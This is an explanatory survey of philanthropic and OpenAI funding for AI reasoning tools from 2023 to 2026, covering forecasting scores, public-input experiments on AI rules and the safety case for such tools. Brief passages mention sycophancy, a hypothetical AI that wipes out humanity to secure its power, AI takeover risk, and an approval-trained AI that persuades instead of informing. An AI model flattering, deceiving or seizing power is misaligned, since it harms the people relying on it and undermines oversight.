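# Grants and fellowships for AI tools that improve human reasoning, 2023 to 2026

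## What counts as a reasoning tool, and who has paid for them

An AI reasoning tool is an artificial intelligence system meant to improve the judgment of a person or group while leaving the decision to them. Examples include a program that estimates the chance of a coup within the year and one that traces a statistic back to its original study. Since 2023, a small group of philanthropic funders and the nonprofit of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have offered grants, stipends and prizes to people who build such tools. Several of these funders work mainly on global catastrophic risks, such as loss of control of AI or an engineered pandemic, and hope that better tools will help people handle those risks.

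The field has no settled name. Funders use the terms "AI for human reasoning", "sound reasoning" and "truth-seeking AI", and many people working in it say "epistemics", which means how, and how well, people and institutions form beliefs.

### Three families of tools

Forecasting tools estimate the probability of uncertain events. A civil servant might ask whether a particular country will restrict exports of a certain metal before July. The system searches the news, weighs what it finds and answers "35%", ideally with its reasons. This is called judgmental forecasting, which means giving probabilities for events that can't be forecast with statistical models alone. Weather forecasters have large structured datasets, but nobody has such data for a new technology or a nuclear war between two great powers. The human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually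 accurate judgmental forecasts.

Tools that support individual reasoning help people check claims and arguments. The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, catalogues such tools. It closed in February 2026. A fact-checker in this catalogue traces a claim to its sources, and those sources to their own, then judges whether the claim has support. An argument analyzer breaks a written argument into premises and conclusions, looks for errors and biases in the links between them, and may suggest counterarguments.

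Tools for collective decision-making help a group find out what its members think and sometimes decide what to do. On the online platform Polis, for example, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software clusters people by their votes and shows everyone which statements win support across clusters that otherwise disagree. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) listed Polis among the models for the company's grant program, along with Wikipedia and Community Notes, which lets users of Twitter (now X) add context to posts.

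The families overlap. For example, one idea on Coefficient Giving's list is a program that reads a debate and proposes bets the two sides could make, which would turn their disagreement into forecasts. Funders also pay for work that is not strictly a tool, especially tests of how well existing AI models reason.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters have an agreed way to score their work, which designers of fact-checkers and deliberation platforms lack. The scoring depends on forecasters stating probabilities as numbers. Coefficient Giving notes in its account of the forecasting fund it ran until March 2026 that a person who says "probably" may mean 60% or 90%, so nobody can score the prediction afterwards.

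The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the score for that question is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

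Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose an event's real chance is 70%. A forecaster who states 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as one who says 50%. In general, with a real chance *q* and a stated probability *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

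The score partly measures calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the events in a set happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster gives the likely events 90% and the unlikely ones 10%, and is right nine times in ten. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts carry more information.

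A good Brier score is limited evidence that a tool is worth having. It can be calculated only after the questions resolve, scores on easy and hard question sets aren't comparable, and it doesn't measure whether anyone needed the answer. Coefficient Giving therefore asked for relevance as well as accuracy. It gave the example of a very important election in which a candidate's chance of winning moves from 45% to 60%, a change that doesn't help most people decide what to do. For group decisions, there is no common score. OpenAI encouraged its applicants to establish their own measures, such as participants' satisfaction or shifts in polarization.

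### Why charities pay for software

AI companies already sell systems that look things up, check facts and argue back, so a philanthropist needs a reason to pay for more. Coefficient Giving's reason was that companies might not fix subtle errors and biases that do a product no commercial harm, though it expected them to fix embarrassing failures, such as invented court cases, because customers notice them. Its clearest example of such a bias is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Mild flattery often pleases people, so companies may profit from it.

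That is a prediction about companies, and it matters a lot for the counterfactual impact of a grant, which is the difference the grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. A grant for a fact-checker that a large company would have released a few months later has very little counterfactual impact, however good the fact-checker is.

Many of these funders also favor differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Even people who cannot stop a dangerous technology may be able to influence what arrives before it. For instance, cheap detection of new pathogens is far more valuable if it is in place before the means to engineer them spread. A project that speeds up the protection and the danger equally gains nothing. This is a concern for reasoning tools, because the data and tests that make an AI a better forecaster might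 also help companies build more powerful AI. Coefficient Giving wrote that it had taken the risk seriously and judged the net effect more likely to be good. It cited the modest sums, the focus on particular uses instead of fundamental improvements to models, and the likely gains in transparency and calibration. It also designed its call to avoid encouraging systems with "agentic or deceptive potential" (agentic systems act on their own over many steps). The modest sums are the weakest of these reasons, because a budget too small to speed up AI noticeably may also be too small to protect anyone from it.

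### Before 2023: Ought and Elicit

Funding such tools for the sake of AI safety predates the current programs. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $525,000 to Ought, a new nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, had founded to use machine learning to help people think. Open Philanthropy added $1,000,000 in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, for a total of about $3.1 million. Ought planned to divide the work of thinking between people and algorithms so that the combined system would stay true to human interests even as the algorithms took on more of the work. Open Philanthropy made the first grant because it considered the research important and neglected, saw "minor indications" that Ought was well run, and trusted the judgment of its own technical advisor, Paul Christiano, who was also giving Ought money himself.

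The research turned into a product called Elicit, a research assistant that finds relevant scientific papers, extracts the key information and arranges it by concept. Ought built it on the principle of supervising the reasoning process rather than the outcome. Roughly, this means that people check the steps a system takes to reach an answer, instead of rewarding whatever final answer looks good. Ought argued that this would work better in the short run for open-ended questions, which give no quick signal of success, and would help with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) in the long run. In August 2022 Ought had ten people and described its work as a product-driven approach to alignment.

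Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Most of the charity's staff moved to the company, which raised $9 million. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers used the tool each month. This is an impressive result for a charity that had ten people a year earlier, and it shows that a reasoning tool can attract users and investors. But the number of users doesn't show whether those researchers reached sounder conclusions, let alone whether AI became safer. Nearly every later program has the same gap between evidence of use and evidence of benefit.

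### Four ways to hand out money

Ought received general support, which is money an organization can spend as it sees fit. The later programs mostly offer narrower types of funding, which differ in how much the funder gives, how quickly it decides and how much control it keeps.

A request for proposals is a funder's public call that states what it wants to fund and how it will choose. It suits larger projects. Coefficient Giving expected to pay $100,000 to $1 million for projects of six months to two years, and aimed to give a first response within six to eight weeks. Promising applicants would then talk with a grant investigator, who could ask for more information and help reshape the proposal before the budget was final. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, offers $30,000 to $100,000 through its 2026 call, *Coordination and accountability*. Its review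 takes about three months and favors applicants who will work in person at its sites. After making an award, Foresight requires grantees to report progress and release their work as open source, and it may pay for longer projects in installments that depend on milestones.

OpenAI kept this kind of control in its 2023 call and still moved quickly. It scheduled only 20 days between the deadline and the choice of winners. Each winner received $100,000 and then had 14 weeks to build a prototype, try it with at least 500 participants and publish a report.

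A fellowship pays a person for a period of time, often before the project has taken shape. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's (FLF) *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and guidance from experts. FLF incubates new organizations and is separate from the Future of Life Institute. Fellows had to both scope a project and start building it. FLF influences fellows more through daily contact than through contract terms, and its influence continues after the 12 weeks because it planned to attend their presentations as a possible backer.

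Fast grants are small awards decided within weeks, with little paperwork. In May 2025 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organization, announced a $1 million program of fast grants with the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that trains and funds technologists interested in philosophy (FIRE, 2025). A typical award is $1,000 to $10,000, a decision takes about three weeks, and the grantee has 90 days to produce a working prototype. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* lists the same award size and 90-day limit for new rounds in 2026. The institute asks for no credentials. Because each award is small, the funder can accept many bad picks, but $10,000 does not pay for a careful trial of whether a prototype improves anyone's thinking.

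Unlike a grant, a prize pays after the work is done. In June 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, by Sourbut and Jacobson, announced an FLF competition for the best ways of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge. About $200,000 was set aside, and winners may receive $5,000 to $50,000 each. The funder pays nothing for failures, but it can influence entrants' work only through its choice of problem and its judging. Entrants carry the risk, which favors people who can spare weeks of unpaid effort.

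### The main programs

The table gives the sums funders announced, except in the row for Ought, which shows grants that Open Philanthropy made. Announced plans can shrink. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving told applicants to its call to expect fewer funded projects than it had planned. The sums can also include non-cash support, such as the computing credits in the Cosmos and FIRE pool. The *Democracy x AI Cohort* from Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, concerns democracy in general, but it belongs here because its $1 million plan covers fact-checking and consensus-building.

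The funding pools announced since 2023 with stated dollar amounts total roughly $11 million to $13 million. Coefficient Giving's call accounts for more than two thirds of that.

| Dates | Funder | Money | Size of award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Open Philanthropy | $3,118,333, awarded | $525,000 to $1,593,333 | General support for Ought, which built Elicit |
| May–October 2023 | OpenAI (its nonprofit) | $1 million, announced | $100,000 | Democratic processes for deciding what rules AI should follow |
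| From May 2025 | Cosmos Institute and FIRE | $1 million in cash and computing credits, announced | Typically $1,000–$10,000 | Open-source prototypes of truth-seeking AI |
| July–October 2025 | Future of Life Foundation | No total announced | $25,000–$50,000 stipend | Fellowship for AI tools for epistemics and coordination |
| Call closed February 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $8–10 million, announced, then scaled back | Typically $100,000–$1 million | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning |
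| From June 2026 | Future of Life Foundation | About $200,000, announced | $5,000–$50,000 | Prizes for the AI-built knowledge bases that Sourbut and Jacobson describe |
| Call due in 2026 | Mozilla Foundation | $1 million, announced | Not stated | AI that strengthens democracy |
| Applications due October 31, 2026 | Foresight Institute | No total announced | Typically $30,000–$100,000 | Coordination and oversight of AI, including tools for collective deliberation |

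## 2023: OpenAI's grants for public decisions about AI rules

On May 25, 2023, six months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would give ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Applicants could write their own question or pick one from a list, which included when an AI assistant should give medical advice, how far it should adapt to its user's tastes, and how varied the people should be in pictures of "a CEO". OpenAI limited the program to questions about how models behave because it could test the answers by changing a model as the public recommended and comparing it with the original.

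One reason OpenAI gave for the grants was that no single person, company or country should dictate the many choices about an AI's conduct that laws leave open. It also wanted its models to reflect the public's values, and it described the grants as a step toward democratic oversight of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) and eventually of superintelligence.

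OpenAI's grantees mostly tried to find out what people want and to combine the answers into something a developer could use, whereas Ought had tried to help people think better. This work can make AI safer only if a developer or a regulator acts on the result, and OpenAI did not promise to. It said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than progress in the methods.

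### The ten teams

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams, with members from 12 countries. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024), OpenAI's account of lessons from the program, says that far more than ten teams were qualified. The table summarizes the teams' methods, as described in the repository where OpenAI shares their code.

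| Team | Method |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts and laypeople judge example cases, which then guide decisions about new ones |
| Collective Dialogues | Large text discussions, from which software picks out points of agreement |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small-group video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Chatbot interviews about values, combined into a "moral graph" |
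| Aligned | Large groups write guidelines live, with an algorithm like that of Community Notes |
| Generative Social Choice | A language model condenses free-text opinions into a few representative statements |
| Inclusive.AI | Underserved groups vote on AI rules, with tokens that show how strongly they feel |
| Rappler | A Philippine news organization links online and in-person discussions of polarizing topics |
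| Ubuntu-AI | A platform pays African artists and designers for data about their work |
| Recursive Public | vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, and the think tank Chatham House adapt vTaiwan's method to AI |

Several of these teams thought a list of general principles was a poor way to instruct a model. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, Kevin Feng of the Case Law team discussed the rule that an AI should consider both sides of a controversial political issue. He imagined a user asking how the Green Party's policy on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives. These are four Canadian parties, so "both sides" gives the model little help. People writing a rule can use a collection of such cases to see where it is inadequate.

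### Generative Social Choice: five statements for a hundred people

A vote can only choose among the options on the ballot. The 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, offered no compromise between staying in the European Union and leaving it, though a compromise might have had more support than either. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write options that nobody had proposed and to predict how each participant would rate them. The process produces a slate, a short list of statements that represents participants' different opinions in proportion to how common they are.

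In November 2023, they ran a pilot with 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, and asked them how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The participants read some background, answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements.

The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for two tasks. It predicted how a participant would rate a new statement, based on that participant's survey answers, and it drafted statements that a group would rate highly, based on the group's answers. Drafting was harder, because the model tended to produce bland statements meant to please everyone when it was given a large group all at once. The researchers therefore had it write several drafts, some from everyone's answers, some from those of five random people and some from clusters of like-minded participants. They then picked the draft with the best predicted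 ratings.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that its 20 strongest supporters all rate it at least that highly. It assigns those 20 people to the statement, then repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements.

Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* participants are divided as evenly as possible among *k* statements. If a group of at least *n*/*k* participants would all rate some other statement at a level θ or higher, the condition requires that at least one of them also rates their assigned statement at θ or higher. In the pilot, *n*/*k* is 20, so the guarantee covers any such group of 20 or more people.

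To prove this, suppose such a neglected group exists, and consider the first round in which the process assigned any of its members. Until then the whole group was available, so the better statement would have had a 20th-highest rating of at least θ. The process always picks the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so the one it picked must also have had a 20th-highest rating of at least θ. All 20 people assigned in that round therefore rate their statement at θ or higher. But at least one of them belongs to the neglected group, whose members all rate their assigned statements below θ by assumption, which is a contradiction.

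The guarantee covers only groups of at least 20 people who agree, however strongly a smaller group feels, and it is met once one member of the group is satisfied. It also assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. In a later version of the work, on abortion and with the newer model GPT-4o, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but because they contain errors, the mathematical guarantee no longer strictly holds.

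The researchers tested the slate on 100 new people. Of these, 75 said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly", which gives the project's headline figure of 93 out of 100. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, to get the best fit. The statements were also hard to dislike, and the first three all asked for privacy or for users' control over their data. The abortion study was a harder test because it compared the slate with a second one. There, 84 of 100 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings, against 78 for the comparison slate, so the method seems to help, but most of the satisfaction doesn't depend on it.

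### Democratic Fine-Tuning: from interviews to a moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, the nonprofit behind Democratic Fine-Tuning, doubted that collecting opinions was the right place to start. Participants in public consultations about AI had endorsed statements such as "The AI should be fun", which give a model very little guidance. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out to collect values instead of opinions. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend expresses a value by looking for one quiet enough for an intimate talk, but not by looking for one that is open.

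Their trial involved 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three deliberately divisive questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 used.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant what the AI should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about a time they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card. The team merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 values.

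The team then asked participants which values were wiser. It considered one value wiser than another if a person who learns to live by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, the narrator relied on discipline and routine until they felt exhausted, then discovered through a talk about astronomy that curiosity was a better motivation. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labeled it with the context in which it applied. The resulting moral graph had 100 arrows.

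The team used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, to find the leading values in each context. It scores each value by the arrows pointing to it and gives more weight to arrows from values with high scores. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, the first participant's judgment also raises D's score.

The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, even if others had voted a different value wiser. In conversations with women who had had or considered an abortion, the value expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a plain count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can rank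 values based on relevant experience highly without anyone choosing the experts in advance, but the evidence is thin because it covers only one value on one topic.

The larger doubt is how much of the agreement came from GPT-4. It wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and participants then said whether it was one. The team acknowledges this risk and doesn't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. Some of the agreement in the graph may also come from objections lost in the interviews. In a transcript the team published, a woman who called abortion murder received a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that it should apply only to Christians, since she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot reassured her that the card would not be used for everyone, and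 she still accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value, with no sign that it had added her condition to the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. So the trial tested how people felt about the process and its output, but could not show whether a model trained on the graph would give better advice.

### Collective Dialogues: policies that both parties support

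The Collective Dialogues team came closest to producing text that an AI company could adopt. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which 250 to 300 Americans first learned about an issue and discussed it in writing on a platform called Remesh. Software then ranked their statements by support in the least supportive demographic group, a method known as bridging, so a statement popular only with the young or only with Democrats scored badly. GPT-4 turned the top statements into draft clauses, experts revised them, a second group of citizens commented, and 1,000 new people voted on the final policy.

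The team did this three times, for medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000 in payments to participants. Between 75% and 81% of voters supported the final policies, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the team measured. Even the vaccine policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, among Independents and among Republicans.

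The figures are impressive for such a cheap process, but vague policies can win broad support. One of the most popular clauses, with 85% support on average, was roughly that the policy should be updated regularly. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process has no objective measure of policy quality and may not work well for long or technical rules. The process also depends heavily on the organizers, who choose the experts, select the clauses and decide which edits to make.

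### Shifting opinions, missing people and stubborn minorities

Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company that consults the public only once may therefore be acting on passing opinions. OpenAI concluded that a good process should look for more stable, fundamental values, as the moral graph is meant to, and should run often enough to detect real changes in people's views.

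Unequal access was harder to fix. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with little internet access. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how AI models behave. All three projects above recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so their samples could match the population by age, race and party and still contain too many people who like AI. Language was also a barrier for Rappler, which struggled to transcribe its discussions in the Philippines because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked poorly with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

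Polarization remained a problem even for methods designed to overcome it. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team met a few people who thought it was always wrong to restrict which questions an AI assistant may answer. Majority voting gave results they strongly opposed. Bridging across demographic groups doesn't help them much if they are spread thinly across all those groups, and Generative Social Choice would guarantee them a voice only if there were enough of them to qualify for a statement. OpenAI had asked applicants to make sure minority opinions could have influence. The teams improved on a simple vote in some respects, but none of these three methods protects a small minority with intense views.

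Some participants were also nervous about letting AI write policy at all. The Collective Dialogues team found that people trusted its process more because humans still handled some steps, such as the experts' revision of the clauses and the final vote.

### The charge of public relations

In January 2024, a reporter for the technology site VentureBeat wrote that she had giggled at the idea of OpenAI attempting democratic governance, and asked whether the effort was more than a "PR stunt" by a company under scrutiny from regulators. She interviewed two OpenAI employees who worked on it, Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, but the article quotes no direct answer to that question. They spoke mainly about how hard the task was. Eloundou admitted that many would call it a "moonshot" and said they would try their best, and Lee compared it to democracy itself, which needs continual effort.

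Lee said more about OpenAI's motives in its recorded talk three months later. He argued that nobody should trust a small group to always make the best choices for the rest of humanity. He also said public input would serve OpenAI's own interests by increasing trust in its models, making severe action by legislators less likely, and helping the company sell products suited to local markets. OpenAI clearly expected the program to help its reputation, among other benefits, though this doesn't show that the program was insincere.

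The more serious question is who has the final say. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, a report for *Time*, Perrigo (2024) described how OpenAI sought advice from Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, and he raised the issue of whether the results would bind the company. In a newsletter about the story, Perrigo asked what would happen when the incentives of capital conflict with the will of the people. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who saw a new chance for "mass-scale direct democracy" because AI could chat with everybody and learn their preferences. But democracy also requires that people can overrule those in charge, and OpenAI's program gave nobody that power.

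### From the grants to the Model Spec

OpenAI published its lessons in January 2024 and announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models and to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. In April, Lee said the team was incorporating several of these prototypes into OpenAI's development and deployment processes. He didn't say which models the prototypes had affected, or how.

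The later work centered on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published a major update to it in February 2025. The accompanying post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules.

In August, OpenAI published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these disagreements to propose edits to the Spec.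 After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it notes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

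The study also falls short of the standard that OpenAI set for its grantees. In 2023 OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome through a transparent procedure. In 2025 the participants ranked answers individually, and OpenAI's staff made the decisions in private. The study is closer to careful market research than to what the ten teams had tried to build. It does have one advantage over their work, because OpenAI said it would change an official document as a result.

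OpenAI wrote that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec. This is the clearest documented path from public opinion toward a deployed model, but the post reports no comparison of a model's behavior before and after the changes. The changes also came from a new survey, not from the teams' findings, and OpenAI's accounts don't name any deployed model that behaves differently because of a 2023 grant. OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists among the company's ways of gathering public feedback.

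Work on some of the methods has continued outside OpenAI. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a new, larger moral graph. Two members of the Generative Social Choice team and a new colleague developed the team's approach further in a sequel with the same main title (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025). The sequel presents a new algorithm and a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

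## 2024: The case for reasoning tools as safety work

OpenAI's grantees had asked the public how AI should behave. In 2024 a few researchers argued for using AI to help people think instead. They reasoned that people with better AI advice would be less likely to blunder into a catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case in April in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), which invited others to develop it. Lukas Finnveden gave a fuller version in August in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI.

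The case expanded over the next two years. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, gave equal weight to tools that help groups cooperate. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduced a series on specific tools that someone could build. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the 2025 paper and ran its own fellowship for such tools later that year, so the people making the argument had ties to the people funding it.

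The argument has four premises: AI will confront people with high-stakes decisions and little time to make them; bad judgment and failures to cooperate are a main route to catastrophe; AI can reduce both; and work done now affects which tools exist when people need them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. That could still justify spending a few million dollars, given what is at stake, but the argument depends on all four premises.

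### Hard decisions and little time

Cotton-Barratt expected advanced AI to put people in situations so new that experience would be a poor guide. They might have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights, for example, without knowing whether those systems are conscious. Forethought compared humanity to space travelers who land on an unknown planet and open the airlock without checking whether there is air outside, so that they would survive only by luck.

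The speed of AI progress matters because people usually learn to live with a technology by making mistakes and correcting them. If AI advances slowly enough for courts, legislators and companies to do that again, special tools for foresight add much less. These authors argued that fast progress is likely enough to prepare for, though none proved that AI will advance too fast for this kind of correction. Finnveden (2024) explicitly chose the projects in *Project ideas* for worlds where transformative AI arrives within about ten years.

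The premise could also fail if people stop making the important decisions. Finnveden noted that once AIs make every choice that affects a person's power, that person has less reason to hold accurate beliefs. Cotton-Barratt's version allows for this, because he wanted wiser AI systems as well as better-advised people. He imagined an AI that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, regrets it.

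### Unforced errors and races

Finnveden thinks judgment matters so much mainly because hardly anyone wants the worst outcomes. The great majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the risk. He wrote that if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it, his own probability of a takeover would more than halve. This is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people's beliefs are already reasonable. A tool that made a few officials' beliefs somewhat more accurate would reduce the risk by much less.

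Cotton-Barratt was concerned with a broader class of mistakes. He defined wisdom roughly as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, and contrasted it with a plan in which every step is clever but the original goal is forgotten. Some of these errors would be philosophical. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the example of people handing the universe to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreating conscious ones.

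However, accurate beliefs may not be enough. Two AI companies can both understand that racing is dangerous and still race, because each expects the other to. This is why the later papers emphasize coordination so heavily. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that much better coordination may be close to necessary for getting safely through the arrival of powerful AI, since competition otherwise pushes developers to go as fast as they can.

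This premise could be wrong in several ways. A small group might want a catastrophe and be able to cause one, though Finnveden strongly suspects that everyone else could stop them. Controlling advanced AI might be so hard that even well-informed, cooperative people would fail. The most troubling possibility is that leaders misjudge the risk because they profit from doing so.

 

Finnveden acknowledges that political and selfish motives distort beliefs today and won't disappear on their own. He hopes that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. Better tools could make it that clear, although they can't do much for people who don't want to ask.

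### What AI could add to human judgment

Copying software costs almost nothing, so AI could give many more people the kind of advice that only rich organizations can buy today. Finnveden also expects AI to improve the study of reasoning. Unlike with a human expert, an experimenter can control exactly what an AI has read and run it repeatedly with different strategies to see which ones work.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on collective epistemics, describes software that would add context to misleading posts anywhere on the internet and software that would highlight manipulative rhetoric as people read. Checking a tweet might take 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) and cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Checking everything one person reads would cost much more per reader. An hour's reading is about 600 sentences,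 and five 1,000-token checks on each would use 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, possibly hundreds of dollars.

Most of the benefit would come from changes in what people write. Lying is often worthwhile where it is common and goes unpunished. Forethought hopes that easy checking could move a society away from that state and toward one where people routinely check claims and honesty is usually the best policy. This would make it harder to gain power through manipulation and easier to notice a growing danger. The idea is plausible, but it requires many people to use and trust the tools, and Forethought expects that most people won't seek them out.

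For coordination, Forethought suggests that each side in a negotiation could have its own AI delegate. The delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator, which could take confidential information from both sides and look for a deal without revealing it. One obstacle is that a party can gain by lying to the mediator. A seller who would accept $100, for example, may get a higher price by claiming a minimum of $150. Impossibility theorems show that no system can remove all such incentives without giving up many good deals. Forethought hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile, or hard to do profitably.

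The most fundamental problem is knowing whether advice is good. Researchers can't score a new concept the way they score a forecast, so it is hard to tell whether the concept clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying. An AI trained on human approval may learn to persuade instead of inform. Finnveden proposed testing methods on forecasts one to twelve months ahead. Researchers would find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate forecasts, then rely on those kinds for longer-range questions. A team would also make the AI as subtly misleading as possible and see whether its users noticed. If they didn't, nobody should trust the same setup on questions that can't be checked.

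### Why start before the tools are good

If companies will build good reasoning tools anyway, a funder can only make them arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think an earlier arrival can make enough of a difference. They expect a speedup of only weeks or months for obviously profitable applications, but many months or even years for those that companies neglect. Suppose a protective tool is due six months after the danger it guards against. A seven-month speedup would have it ready before the danger arrives, but a three-month speedup would still leave it three months late.

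Finnveden adds that early choices may last. People with poor methods of reasoning can't easily tell which new methods are better, so bad habits persist. People may also accept a truth-seeking method more readily before they know what it will conclude, because learning that it contradicts their views gives them a reason to oppose it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, list the ways this premise could fail. The market might fill the gap first, or companies might cut back their own work when charities fund it. New models might make the work useless, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. They suggest picking neglected applications and durable products such as good datasets, and note that the market may take a year or two to adjust.

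Finnveden, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt differ on how much short-lived gains are worth. Finnveden expects that much of the work that improves AI reasoning today won't matter after a couple of years, citing the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. He therefore prefers tests, automatically generated forecasting questions and research on how people can check an AI's claims. He also values demonstrations that might persuade AI companies and governments to invest, though he isn't sure they would work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are more willing to pay for improvements that the next model will make obsolete, provided they help during a critical period.

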